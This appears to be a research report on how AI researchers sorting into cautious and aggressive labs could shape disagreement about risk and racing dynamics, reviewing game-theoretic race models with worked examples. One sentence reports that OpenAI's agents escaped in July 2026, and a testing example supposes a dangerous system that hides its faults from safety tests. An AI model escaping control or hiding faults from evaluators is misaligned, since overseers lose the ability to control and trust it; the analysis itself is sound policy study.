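A group's views can also become more extreme if its members hear mostly one side's arguments, even if nobody is biased against the other side. Suppose two colleagues can each keep only six arguments in mind, and both start with four for worry and two against. One tells the other a new argument for worry, which displaces an old one against it. The listener now has five for and one against, and is more worried than either was before. *Differentiation without Distancing. Explaining Bi-Polarization of Opinions without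 Negative Influence* simulates this process in groups of 20, a plausible size for a work team, and varies how strongly agents prefer partners who already agree with them, with 500 runs at each setting. According to the paper's theory, exchanging arguments splits a group into opposing camps only if people choose like-minded partners. In the simulation, the split was stronger when agents could keep fewer arguments in mind. Labs might therefore drift less if staff wrote down the arguments against their position and reread them, although the simulation doesn't test that.

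Agreement can also affect how much people trust each other. In the simulations reported in *Knowledge through social networks*, agents judge a source's reliability partly by whether it matches what they expect. This is often sensible, since a thermometer that reads 40°C in a snowstorm is probably broken, and in some settings it made the agents more accurate. But when outside evidence was less reliable, it polarised agents who had started out identical. Evidence about AI catastrophe is very unreliable, which suggests that researchers could come to trust their colleagues mainly for agreeing with them. A desire for approval may add to the drift. *Polarized Ukraine 2014* describes social comparison theory, which holds that people work out their group's average view and then express a slightly more extreme one to look good.

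In Van den Steen's 2010 model, a firm's employees share beliefs partly because the firm screens for like-minded people and such people choose to join it. Their beliefs then grow more alike as they learn together from projects that their manager directs. This shared culture is stronger in firms that are old and successful, that have a manager with firm views, and that give employees important decisions to make. It is also stronger among the employees who matter most to the firm, and it persists as staff leave and are replaced.

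Two labs that run different projects would therefore learn different things. An aggressive lab that releases ten models without a disaster may conclude that releases are safe, while a cautious lab that spends the same period searching for dangerous behaviour may find some and grow more worried. This comparison between labs is an inference from Van den Steen's model. The model also raises the possibility that success produces a strong culture, rather than the reverse, as people usually assume. A lab's confidence could then result from a lucky run.

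A cautious lab can also get stuck with too high an estimate of risk. *Social Learning with Endogenous Information and the Countervailing Effects of Homophily* (2026) models people who find out whether a risky action is safe only by watching others take it. When a group seldom takes the risk and its members have few contacts, listening more to one another (homophily) deprives them of information, and they herd towards the safe action. With enough contacts, homophily can instead help them learn. This applies only partly to AI, because a lab might watch many harmless releases and still learn little about the risk of a rare catastrophe.

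### Why shared evidence may not settle the disagreement

All these mechanisms involve people who reason imperfectly or hear only part of the evidence. Aumann (1976) proves in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two ideal reasoners must assign the same probability to an event if they started with the same prior and their updated probabilities are common knowledge, even if each has private information. A prior is the probability someone would assign before seeing any evidence. Common knowledge means that both people know the probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

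Aumann illustrates the idea with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out thinking every bias equally likely, and each sees a different toss. The one who sees heads puts the chance of heads next time at 2/3, and the one who sees tails puts it at 1/3. Once they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson observe, in a passage reproduced by Econlib (2015), that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

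Agreeing becomes harder when neither person knows how much evidence the other has seen. If one person sees three heads and a tail and the other sees three tails and a head, their estimates are again 2/3 and 1/3. But each estimate could also have come from a single toss, so each person may be inclined to trust their own evidence more. They have to keep exchanging revised estimates until they agree. This suggests that a lab that hears only a rival's risk estimate has the same difficulty, since it can't tell whether the estimate is based on a year of testing or a hunch.

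Labs don't come close to meeting the theorem's conditions. Rivals have commercial reasons to overstate or understate the danger, so they may not believe each other's stated estimates. Even sincere estimates might not lead to agreement. In an example of Aumann's, two people hold probabilities of 1/2 and 1/3 and know each other's figures, but still differ because one isn't sure what the other knows. If two labs began with different priors, exchanging evidence need not bring their estimates closer.

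*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that people with different priors can keep disagreeing despite plentiful public evidence if they are slightly unsure how to interpret it. Suppose two researchers watch thousands of safety tests on the same AI system. Both were almost certain that a safe system would pass about 95% of them and a dangerous one about 70%, but the pass rate settles at 85%. One researcher thinks a safe system facing badly designed tests is ten times more likely to produce this result than a dangerous system that hides its faults. The other thinks the dangerous system is ten times more likely to produce it. If both began with a 50% probability that the system is dangerous, they end at about 9% and 91%. Running another thousand tests would only confirm the 85% pass rate, so it would not bring them closer.

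For every standard model in which evidence produces agreement, Acemoglu and colleagues construct a vanishingly small doubt about interpretation that leaves both people nearly certain, in advance, that they will end up with substantially different beliefs. Whether a small doubt does this depends largely on how quickly people's probabilities fall off for more surprising results. Agreement survives if they fall off very fast, as in a normal distribution, but can break down if they fall off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution.

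The two people's beliefs can also stay close together for long periods before finer details of the data drive them apart. So two labs' estimates could converge for a few years while the underlying disagreement remained. All of this can happen without sorting, but sorting might also put researchers who read the tests the same way in the same lab, where nobody proposes the other reading.

### How much colleagues' agreement is worth

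Researchers can be right to grow more confident when others agree with them. Suppose two researchers each put the chance of danger at 50%, and each then finds independent evidence that doubles the odds. Each is now at 67%, and after they share their evidence, both should be at 80%. If a lab's average estimate becomes more extreme after discussion, its staff may simply have pooled what they knew.

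If colleagues work at a lab because they agree with it, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the lab is right. For example, a researcher at the cautious lab might initially give a 50% chance that AI is dangerous. She believes that 70% of all researchers would be worried if it were dangerous, and 30% if it were safe. If the lab had hired without regard to belief, and her colleagues had formed their views independently, learning that nine of her ten colleagues are worried should make her more than 99% sure that AI is dangerous.

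Now suppose that worried researchers are nine times as likely as unworried ones to end up at her lab. About 95% of its staff would then be worried if AI were dangerous, and about 79% if it were safe. The nine out of ten she sees is between those figures, so her estimate should rise only to about 54%. A researcher who overlooked this selection would become far too confident that AI is dangerous, and researchers who made the same mistake at the aggressive lab would become far too relaxed.

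In this example, researchers at the lab should give their one unworried colleague's opinion about as much weight as the opinions of eight worried ones, because the lab attracts so few unworried people. A worried colleague's opinion would deserve similar weight at the aggressive lab. Sorting therefore tends to remove the people whose opinions their colleagues could learn the most from.

What colleagues say may also differ from what they think. Li and Van den Steen (2019), in *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?*, analyse how an organisation's norms can drift away from its members' private beliefs when people enforce norms that go against their own views. They find such norms more likely in attractive organisations. A researcher at a sought-after lab might hear only confidence from colleagues who have private doubts, and would need something like an anonymous survey to discover those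 doubts.

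## Race models in which labs disagree about the danger

Sorting may leave two competing labs choosing how fast to develop AI while they disagree about how dangerous it is. The best-known model of an AI race leaves this disagreement out, but it shows how much a lab's behaviour depends on what it expects to happen if a rival wins.

### Capability, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which each lab has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A lab's score is *c* − *s*, and the lab with the highest score builds its system first. The winner's system works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

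A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a lab gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, which is the same for every lab in the model. A lab doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose both labs in a two-lab race know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the chaser can overtake it by setting its own safety just below 0.5. Overtaking is worth about 0.5 to the chaser and conceding is worth half of 0.8, or 0.4, so the chaser overtakes. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.6. At that level, the chaser would have to go down to 0.3 to win, and conceding is also worth 0.3.

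In general, the chaser gives up once *s* − Δ is no greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, where Δ is the leader's advantage in capability. The winner's safety level is therefore

*s* = Δ/*e*,

or 1 if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. A narrow lead or a high enmity makes the outcome more dangerous. The enmity that matters here is the chaser's, since the leader cuts safety only as far as it must to stop the chaser from overtaking.

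Armstrong and colleagues also consider labs that know less. The model draws each lab's capability at random between 0 and μ, so a high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. If *n* labs know nobody's capability, including their own, a lab that cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, but the added danger lowers the lab's expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), again with a maximum of 1. If each lab knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1).

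For two labs with μ at 1, the formulas give the following probabilities of disaster:

| What the labs know | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.75 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 62% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 56% | 67% |

Higher enmity increases the danger in every row, and adding competitors usually does too. Ignorance of capabilities is always the safest condition, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. With five labs at full enmity, the three figures are 80%, 83% and 83%. The result about ignorance concerns information about the labs' capabilities, so it doesn't imply that labs should withhold evidence of danger from one another.

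### How distrust can raise enmity

Armstrong and colleagues assume that all labs agree on how much protection a given safety level provides. Letting labs disagree about this connects the model to sorting, but that extension is this report's inference rather than theirs.

Suppose the chaser is a cautious lab that trusts its own precautions but discounts the leader's by half. It thinks a leader with a safety level of 0.6 has a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. Conceding is now worth 0.15 to the chaser, while overtaking is still worth 0.3, so it keeps racing. The leader has to cut its safety level to 0.4 before the chaser gives up, and at that point the chaser would have to cut its own to 0.1 to win.

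This is the result the original formula would give if enmity were 0.75 instead of 0.5. If *t* is the share of credit the chaser gives to the leader's precautions, its effective enmity is

1 − *t*(1 − *e*).

Sorting can raise effective enmity by lowering *t*. When worried researchers leave one lab for another, people at the second lab have reason to think that fewer researchers at the first will insist on precautions. They may then become more determined to beat the first lab, even by cutting safety, without feeling any hostility towards it.

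This effect depends on how much more dangerous a lab thinks its rival's victory would be than its own. A high risk estimate alone doesn't produce it. If the chaser thought everyone's precautions, including its own, were half as effective, the values of overtaking and conceding would both halve, and the leader could stay at 0.6.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a similar result in a model of two players who choose when to deploy an AI system. If both are equally safe and a catastrophe would hurt both equally, its cost cancels out when a player compares leading with following, however large that cost is. It reappears if a player thinks itself the safer of the two. In a race where the winner takes everything, the gain from leading instead of following is

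π_self*V* − *I* + *D*(π_self − π_rival),

where *V* is the value of the prize, *I* the cost of deploying, *D* the cost of a catastrophe, and each π the player's estimate of the chance that the system in question is safe. Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium".

For example, suppose deploying lowers a player's payoff by 10, a catastrophe lowers it by 50, and the player gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe. If it thinks the rival's system is equally safe, it deploys once the prize exceeds 12.5. If it gives the rival's system only a 70% chance, it deploys once the prize exceeds 6.25. If it also thinks a catastrophe would lower its payoff by 100, it deploys for a prize of any size. So the player that fears catastrophe most can be the most willing to race, provided it trusts its own system more than its rival's. Tan cites the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as people who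 justify going fast in this way, though at most one of their labs can be the safest.

The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that the race is already under way, so a player who waits lets the other deploy. If waiting made it less likely that anyone deployed, a larger potential catastrophe would give players more reason to wait. Tan contrasts the result with work on decisions made before a race begins, where a large enough danger can make mutual restraint stable.

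Sharing the prize is one proposed way to reduce enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends Armstrong and colleagues' model with an agreement that the winner will give a share of its profits to good causes. If the winner gives away half its profits and labs think a donation is 40% as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 0.5 falls to about 0.31, and a leader that is 0.3 ahead can raise its safety level from 0.6 to 0.96.

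The agreement helps much less with distrust. If the chaser gives the leader's precautions half credit, the same donation raises the leader's safety level only from 0.40 to about 0.46. Even if the chaser didn't care who won the prize, its effective enmity would still be 0.5. This suggests that labs that race because they distrust each other's safety work would need some way to check that work, and that sharing profits wouldn't be enough.

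### When the aggressive lab is behind

If the cautious lab leads, the winner's safety level depends on the chaser's incentives and no longer on the leader's distrust. Suppose the chaser, the aggressive lab, trusts both labs equally but thinks the danger at any safety level is only four-fifths of its true value. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader now has to cut its safety level from 0.6 to 0.35 to deter the chaser from overtaking. At that level, the chaser thinks the leader has a 48% chance of success, so it values conceding at 0.24. It values overtaking at 0.24 too, because overtaking would require a safety level of 0.05.

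So a fairly small underestimate of the danger by the aggressive lab does slightly more harm here than the cautious lab's refusal to credit half of its rival's precautions, though which error matters depends on which lab is behind.

Some experimental evidence supports this focus on the chaser. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Being behind pushed players towards the unsafe choice. But the experiment varied a private risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt both players, and Tan's result suggests that this difference could matter a great deal.

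### Whether it helps to give the cautious lab more resources

Sorting also changes what labs can do, since researchers who move to a cautious lab bring their skills with them. This may not make the race safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines the closely related question of whether a subsidy for computing power should go to the more cautious of two labs.

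In their model, each lab buys computing power at a price *r* per unit and divides it between performance and safety. If *X*ₚ goes to performance and *X*ₛ to safety, the lab produces

performance: *p* = *BX*ₚ^β

safety: *s* = *AX*ₛ^α*p*^(−θ).

Here *s* is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90% chance. *B* and *A* measure how productive the two kinds of spending are, and β and α measure how quickly returns change as spending grows. If θ is positive, a more powerful system is harder to make safe. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster unless the lab spends more on safety.

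A lab's chance of winning, *q*ᵢ, is its share of the two labs' total performance. A lab with twice its rival's performance therefore wins two times out of three. Let σᵢ be the chance of avoiding disaster if lab *i* wins. Its expected payoff is then

σᵢ*q*ᵢ − (1 − Σⱼσⱼ*q*ⱼ)*d*ᵢ − *r*(*X*ₛ + *X*ₚ).

The first term is the chance of a safe win, the second is the expected loss from a disaster, and the third is the cost of computing power. In this model, a lab can be cautious because it thinks safety is expensive to achieve (a low *A*) or because it thinks a disaster would cause a very large loss (a high *d*).

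Beliefs about *A* can have a large effect on spending. Suppose α is 0.5, performance is fixed at 1, and two labs each want a 95% chance of avoiding disaster, or odds of 19 to 1. A lab that believes *A* is 10 spends 3.6 units on safety, but one that believes it is 20 spends only 0.9. If the true value is 10, the second lab has odds of only 9.5 to 1, which makes a disaster nearly twice as likely as it intended. (In the full model, labs choose whatever level of safety maximises their payoff, so the optimistic lab may aim for a different level.)

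Jensen and colleagues' Claim 4 is that when two labs disagree enough about *A* and only the winner can cause a disaster, a subsidy does more for safety if it goes to the lab that thinks safety is harder. In one of their tests, the cautious lab correctly believes that *A* is 10 and the other believes it is higher. Subsidising the more optimistic lab may be safer when the gap is moderate, but when the gap is so large that the optimistic lab thinks safety is trivially easy, it is always safer to subsidise the cautious one.

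The claim fails if every lab can cause a disaster whether or not it wins. A cautious lab could then win the race and still suffer from its rival's mistakes. OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 and did far less harm than the disasters in these models, but their escape shows that a lab's systems can get out of control before any lab has won the race.

The results are even less favourable to the cautious lab when caution means fearing how bad a disaster would be. In an appendix, Jensen and colleagues find that for many parameter values it is safer to subsidise the lab that fears a disaster less. If the more fearful lab gets the subsidy, its rival sacrifices safety to keep up, and the fearful lab's own safety spending may not make up for this. Subsidising the less fearful lab reduces its need to spend on performance, and its rival then sacrifices less safety to compete.

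Which lab it is safer to help depends on the model's assumptions. In one example, where one lab thinks a disaster would be twice as bad as the other does, helping the less fearful lab is safer at every value of θ tested. When Jensen and colleagues make safety spending ten times as productive and performance spending half as productive, helping the more fearful lab becomes safer if θ is high enough.

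Surveys of AI researchers mostly measure how likely respondents think a catastrophe is, which is closer to a belief about *A* than to a fear of severe harm, so Claim 4 is probably more relevant to sorting by risk estimate. But a researcher who leaves a lab over a 10% risk may do so because they think extinction would be worse than their colleagues do, not because they think it is more likely.

Jensen and colleagues couldn't prove these claims algebraically. Instead, they had a computer adjust each lab's spending to the best response to the other's until neither lab could gain by changing, and repeated this for many sets of parameter values. They accepted a claim if it held for every set they tested, so exceptions could exist between the tested values. They describe the claims as "robust observations about the model's behavior" rather than strict mathematical results.

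The closest result to a model of researchers changing labs may be Jensen and colleagues' finding that a large enough subsidy to either lab makes a disaster very unlikely, as long as a disaster would also harm the labs to some degree. The rival becomes unable to compete, and the subsidised lab has enough resources to win while also being safe. By inference, an extreme concentration of talent could make the race safer, even if the talent were in the less cautious lab, while a modest shift towards the cautious lab might make the race more dangerous. A subsidy differs from a transfer of researchers, though, because it leaves the rival's resources unchanged, while a researcher who changes employer strengthens one lab and weakens the other.

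### Why labs race when they expect to lose by it

A lab might stay in the race even if it believed winning would do it more harm than good. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people across a wide range of mental work. The firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

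In an invented example, a firm values a safe win at 10 and a catastrophe at −30, and thinks that whoever wins has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. Winning has an expected value of −2 for the firm. If it drops out and a rival wins, it gets 0 if there is no catastrophe and −30 if there is, an expected value of −9. The firm therefore stays in the race, although it would prefer that nobody built the technology. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Wioletta Dziuda as saying that firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

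A researcher can reason the same way, which may be part of why worried people work at AI labs. This reasoning also means that labs can sincerely warn about catastrophe while racing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that a firm might support regulation out of self-interest, because a common rule would reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals.

Their model also has an implication for people who leave a lab to start another, as Anthropic's founders did in 2021. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms increases both total speed and the chance that AGI brings catastrophe. This suggests that a new lab would have to be considerably more cautious than the old one, or make the old one behave better, to offset the added risk.

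In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on its danger depends on how many firms compete. With few competitors, extra resources may make AGI safer because firms can spend more on both safety and speed, so the departure of worried researchers from the industry could delay AGI but make it more dangerous. With more competitors, their departure could both delay AGI and make it less dangerous.

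### A race between two labs that disagree

The following illustration is a much simpler race than those above, with invented numbers, in which beliefs about danger directly determine speed.

Two labs each choose a speed *x* between 0 and 1. Lab *i* wins with probability *x*ᵢ/(*x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ). It believes that its win would bring catastrophe with probability *b*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, so *b*ᵢ is its estimate of the risk at full speed. It values only a safe win of its own, which gives it an expected payoff of

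[*x*ᵢ/(*x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ)] × (1 − *b*ᵢ*x*ᵢ).

Going faster raises the first factor and lowers the second. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the lab's best speed satisfies

*b*ᵢ*x*ᵢ² + 2*b*ᵢ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ = *x*ⱼ.

If both labs believe *b* is 0.6, each chooses a speed of 1/(3 × 0.6), or about 0.56. If 0.6 is also the true figure, the risk of catastrophe is 0.6 × 0.56, or about 33%. The table shows what happens as the labs' beliefs move apart while their average stays at 0.6. The middle row uses the labs' average beliefs after the swap of 25 researchers in the staffing example, and the last row uses their averages if sorting were complete.

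| Cautious lab's belief | Aggressive lab's belief | Cautious lab's speed | Aggressive lab's speed | Aggressive lab's chance of winning | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 58% | 35% |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 66% | 43% |

Partial sorting barely changes the risk, and complete sorting raises it by about ten percentage points. The aggressive lab speeds up by more than the cautious lab slows down, and it also becomes more likely to win. Changing only the cautious lab's belief, from 0.6 to 0.9, would lower the risk to 28%, while changing only the aggressive lab's belief, from 0.6 to 0.3, would raise the risk to 49%.

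The size of the increase depends heavily on how optimistic the aggressive lab becomes, because speed in the example is roughly proportional to 1/*b*. A fall in the estimate from 0.4 to 0.3 therefore raises speed much more than a fall from 0.9 to 0.8. With beliefs of 0.9 and 0.4, the risk is only 35%. A lab's leaders may not respond to risk estimates this way, and they may not act on the average belief of their staff.

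Distrust does not affect these figures because each lab values only its own safe win. Enmity is therefore at its maximum, and a lab has no reason to care how dangerous its rival is. Distrust can matter if each lab instead values a rival's safe win at half its own and judges the rival's danger by its own estimate. With beliefs of 0.9 and 0.3, the cautious lab then chooses a speed of 0.31. It would choose about 0.27 against the same rival if it thought the rival's win would be no more dangerous than its own. So distrust makes the cautious lab somewhat faster, but the aggressive lab's optimism still accounts for most of the danger.

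### If talent follows caution

Sorting might also give the cautious lab better researchers, or more of them. Suppose the cautious lab's belief is 0.9 and the aggressive lab's is 0.3, and each unit of the cautious lab's speed counts double toward winning but adds no extra danger. The cautious lab's chance of winning rises from 34% to 44%, and it slows down from 0.44 to 0.40. But the aggressive lab responds to the stronger competition by speeding up from 0.85 to full speed, and the overall risk rises from 43% to 44%.

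A larger advantage does reduce the risk. If each unit of the cautious lab's speed counts ten times, the lab wins 71% of the time at a speed of 0.25, and the risk falls to 28%. The advantage has to reach about 2.3 before the risk is lower than it was without the extra talent, and almost six before the risk returns to the 33% of two labs that agree. This resembles Jensen and colleagues' finding that a small subsidy can do harm where a very large one helps, though the two models differ in many ways.

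These numbers depend on the chosen formulas, so it is worth changing them one at a time:

| Version of the race | Both believe 0.6 | Beliefs of 0.9 and 0.3 | Same, talent counts double | Same, talent counts tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 33% | 43% | 44% | 28% |
| No upper limit on speed | 33% | 43% | 45% | 37% |
| Danger rises with the square of speed | 20% | 26% | 26% | 18% |
| A rival's safe win is worth half one's own | 20% | 26% | 27% | 21% |

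In all four versions, disagreement raises the risk by a little under a third. Doubling the cautious lab's talent doesn't lower the risk, but a tenfold talent advantage does, by an amount that varies a good deal between versions. In the original version, part of that benefit arises because speed can't exceed 1, which stops the aggressive lab from responding fully. Without that limit, the aggressive lab's speed rises to 1.34, and the risk is 37% instead of 28%.

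The assumed true danger scales every figure in the table equally. If the true coefficient were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the figures would all halve, and disagreement would still increase the risk by the same proportion.

A more radical change to the model could alter the conclusion. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) analyses competitors whose activity threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. In equilibrium they all choose the same level of activity, even if they value winning differently, and only the most reckless competitor determines which levels can be equilibria. This suggests that making a cautious lab more worried would have no effect on such a race, while making the most reckless lab less worried could be very harmful. Adding competitors reduces recklessness in this model, the opposite of what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find.

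The two-lab example also suggests that a cautious lab can reduce the risk even if it doesn't win. According to UChicago Harris, a firm in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model that can credibly commit to going slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too. The same happens in the two-lab example. Suppose the labs have beliefs of 0.9 and 0.3 and equal talent, and the cautious lab commits to a speed of 0.3 instead of 0.44. The aggressive lab then slows from 0.85 to 0.74, because it has less to fear from a slower rival, and the risk falls from 43% to 37%.

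Both labs are better off by their own estimates, but the cautious lab's expected payoff rises only from 0.206 to 0.210, because it gives up some of its chance of winning in exchange for a safer win. The commitment has to be binding, because once the aggressive lab has slowed to 0.74, the cautious lab would do best to speed back up to 0.43.

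## Race models in which a rival may never stop

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why stopping is hard even when both sides would like to stop together. Unlike the labs in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which choose their safety levels once, Fudenberg and Koh's firms decide at every moment whether to go on, so each has to guess whether its rival would follow if it stopped.

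### A limit on the race

Two firms develop a technology at the same steady speed. Either can stop at any time, but a firm that stops can't start again. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, which gives it a reason to fear falling behind, much as enmity does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Development also carries a hazard, the rate at which a disaster strikes and ends both firms' profits for good. The hazard depends only on the more advanced firm's technology, and it disappears once both have stopped. A firm that stops alone therefore falls behind and still faces the hazard.

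If a firm's rival has already stopped, continuing a little longer raises all the firm's later profits but risks losing them entirely. The firm should stop once the hazard rate exceeds the rate at which progress raises its profits. Suppose progress raises profits at a rate of 50% a year, and the hazard rate starts at 10% a year and grows at a rate of 40% a year. The firm should then stop after about four years, when the hazard rate reaches 50% a year.

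Fudenberg and Koh prove that neither firm goes past this kind of limit if each immediately sees when the other stops and both know that they are rational. A firm that stops at the limit knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to continue alone. The limit is further out when the market rewards being ahead. In one of their examples, the limit is a technology level of about 1.0 if market shares don't depend on technology, and about 3.5 if a one-unit lead multiplies a firm's share, relative to its rival's, by 2.7.

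Both firms in the model know the true hazard. If sorting left two labs with different estimates of it, the less worried lab would determine how long the race lasted. Suppose one lab in the four-year example thinks the hazard is half as high, so it won't stop until about 5.8 years have passed. The more worried lab gains nothing by stopping at four years, because its rival's work exposes it to the same hazard, so it continues too. By the more worried lab's estimate, the chance of disaster before both stop rises from 63% to 89%. This extension is an inference, but the only change it makes to the model is to let the labs' beliefs about the hazard differ.

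### When news of a stop arrives late

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that when one firm stops, its rival learns of this only after a random delay. During the delay, the rival keeps advancing, the firm that stopped loses profits to it, and the hazard continues.

They illustrate this with a constant hazard high enough that both firms would do best to stop together immediately. If the unit of time is a year, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 25%. Firms discount future profits at 10% a year, and the hazard rate is 1, so a year of racing has a 63% probability of causing disaster. A firm's future profits are then worth 10 times its current annual profit if both firms stop now, 1.18 times if both race forever, and 0.74 times if it stops and its rival never does.

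If news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive, racing forever is an equilibrium, since neither firm gains by stopping first. The critical rate of detection (one divided by the average delay) is

*r*α/(λ − α + β),

where *r* is the discount rate, λ the hazard rate, and α and β the effects of a firm's own progress and its rival's on its profits. A less dangerous technology therefore needs faster news. With a hazard rate of 0.6, the critical delay falls to seven years.

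When news travels faster than this, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of the example. But each would rather stop second, after seeing proof that its rival has stopped, so both may continue for longer than either wants. If detection is fast enough, the maximum length of this extra racing shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay.

### Doubt about whether the rival would ever stop

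A firm may also doubt that its rival would follow if it stopped. In the last version of the model, each firm either is willing to stop when that serves its interests or never stops. Fudenberg and Koh call the second type "crazy". Each firm knows its own type, and both assign the same probability *p* to their rival being willing to stop.

A plan to stop together is tempting to break. A firm could race on until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and then stop too. Let *W* be the value of doing this when the rival is willing to stop. The plan holds if

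*p*(10 − *W*) ≥ (1 − *p*)(1.18 − 0.74).

The left side is what a firm expects to lose by waiting for proof from a rival that is willing to stop, and the right side is what it expects to save by not stopping when its rival will never stop.

Stopping first, with no plan, is harder to justify. If *F* is its value when the rival is willing and follows once it hears the news, stopping first beats racing forever if

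*p*(*F* − 1.18) ≥ (1 − *p*)(1.18 − 0.74).

With an average delay of two years, *W* is 5.45 and *F* is 3.24, which produces three regions of trust:

| Trust | Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What willing firms do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 8.7% | Always race forever |
| Medium | 8.7% to 17.4% | May all stop at once, or may all race forever |
| High | Above 17.4% | Can stop at once, and are limited in how likely they are to race forever |

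In the low region, disaster is certain. In the medium region, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, and a firm that expects its rival to race can't improve matters by stopping alone. In the high region, the probability that two willing firms race forever is at most the square of the threshold odds divided by the actual odds. If *p* is 50%, this upper limit is about 4%.

"High trust" is still a poor guide to safety. With *p* at 50% and independent types, there is a 75% chance that at least one firm will never stop and, in this model, will eventually cause a disaster. The thresholds are low only because the hazard is extreme. With a hazard rate of 0.6, the medium region disappears and firms race forever unless *p* is at least 38%.

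Faster detection can hurt before it helps. Suppose *p* is 10%, and only the average delay changes:

| Average delay | Value of waiting for proof (*W*) | Value of stopping first (*F*) | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 5.5 | 3.2 | Medium |
| One year | 6.9 | 4.7 | Low |
| Six months | 8.1 | 6.3 | High |

When the delay falls from two years to one, the firms no longer stop together. Each loses so little by waiting for proof that it won't stop on trust, but stopping first still isn't worthwhile, so neither firm stops. At six months, a rival would respond quickly enough to make stopping first worthwhile. Even then, trust is only just high enough, and the formula allows up to a 59% chance that two willing firms never stop. So a modest improvement in how well labs can observe each other could do harm if they barely trust each other.

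### What departures might tell a rival

If worried researchers visibly leave a lab, its rivals may conclude that the lab is less likely to stop. Suppose the cautious lab thinks there is a 20% chance that the aggressive lab is willing to stop, which counts as high trust when the delay is two years. Suppose also that a well-publicised resignation over risk is twice as likely at a lab that would never stop as at one that would. One such resignation from the aggressive lab lowers the cautious lab's estimate to 11%, which is medium trust. A second lowers it to 6%, and the cautious lab then keeps racing even if both labs would have been willing to stop.

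This inference goes beyond the model, which doesn't include the firms' staff. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that the two firms trust each other equally, while sorting would probably lower trust in the aggressive lab and raise it in the cautious one. The increase might not make up for the decrease, because a joint stop requires each lab to trust the other enough. If the cautious lab trusts the aggressive one too little, they won't stop together, however much the aggressive lab trusts the cautious one.

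Resignations are also hard to interpret. If people leave both kinds of lab at the same rate, because of pay or exhaustion, a rival learns nothing from a resignation. Jacob Coxon left OpenAI and then Anthropic for similar reasons, so a rival that treated each departure as evidence would have judged the supposedly cautious lab to be less cautious too. Rivals can learn more from a resignation if the person who left knew how the lab's leaders would behave under pressure, but outsiders can rarely judge whether the person knew.

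In the model, a firm's type is fixed, so departures could change only what rivals believe about it. At a real lab, they might also change whether the lab would stop. If leaders would stop only because their staff refused to continue, the lab will no longer stop once those staff leave, and rivals are right to trust it less. If leaders would stop anyway, the same departures make rivals wrongly suspicious. At Davos, Hassabis and Amodei described the preferences of a firm willing to stop, and Jakub Pachocki warned about scaling at full speed after his lab had already lost worried staff. These statements don't prove that their labs would stop, since a lab that never intended to stop could benefit from persuading its rivals to do so.

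A rational lab can behave like the type that never stops. In the example with a constant hazard, a firm whose rival has stopped will also stop only if the hazard rate is above 0.5, the rate at which its own progress raises profits. A lab that estimates the hazard at 0.4 would keep going alone, and its rival couldn't distinguish it from a "crazy" firm. The lab's own hazard estimate may be the stronger link between sorting and the model, because it depends on what the remaining staff and leaders believe and doesn't require rivals to interpret resignations. Nobody appears to have measured whether labs revise their expectations of a rival when its researchers leave.

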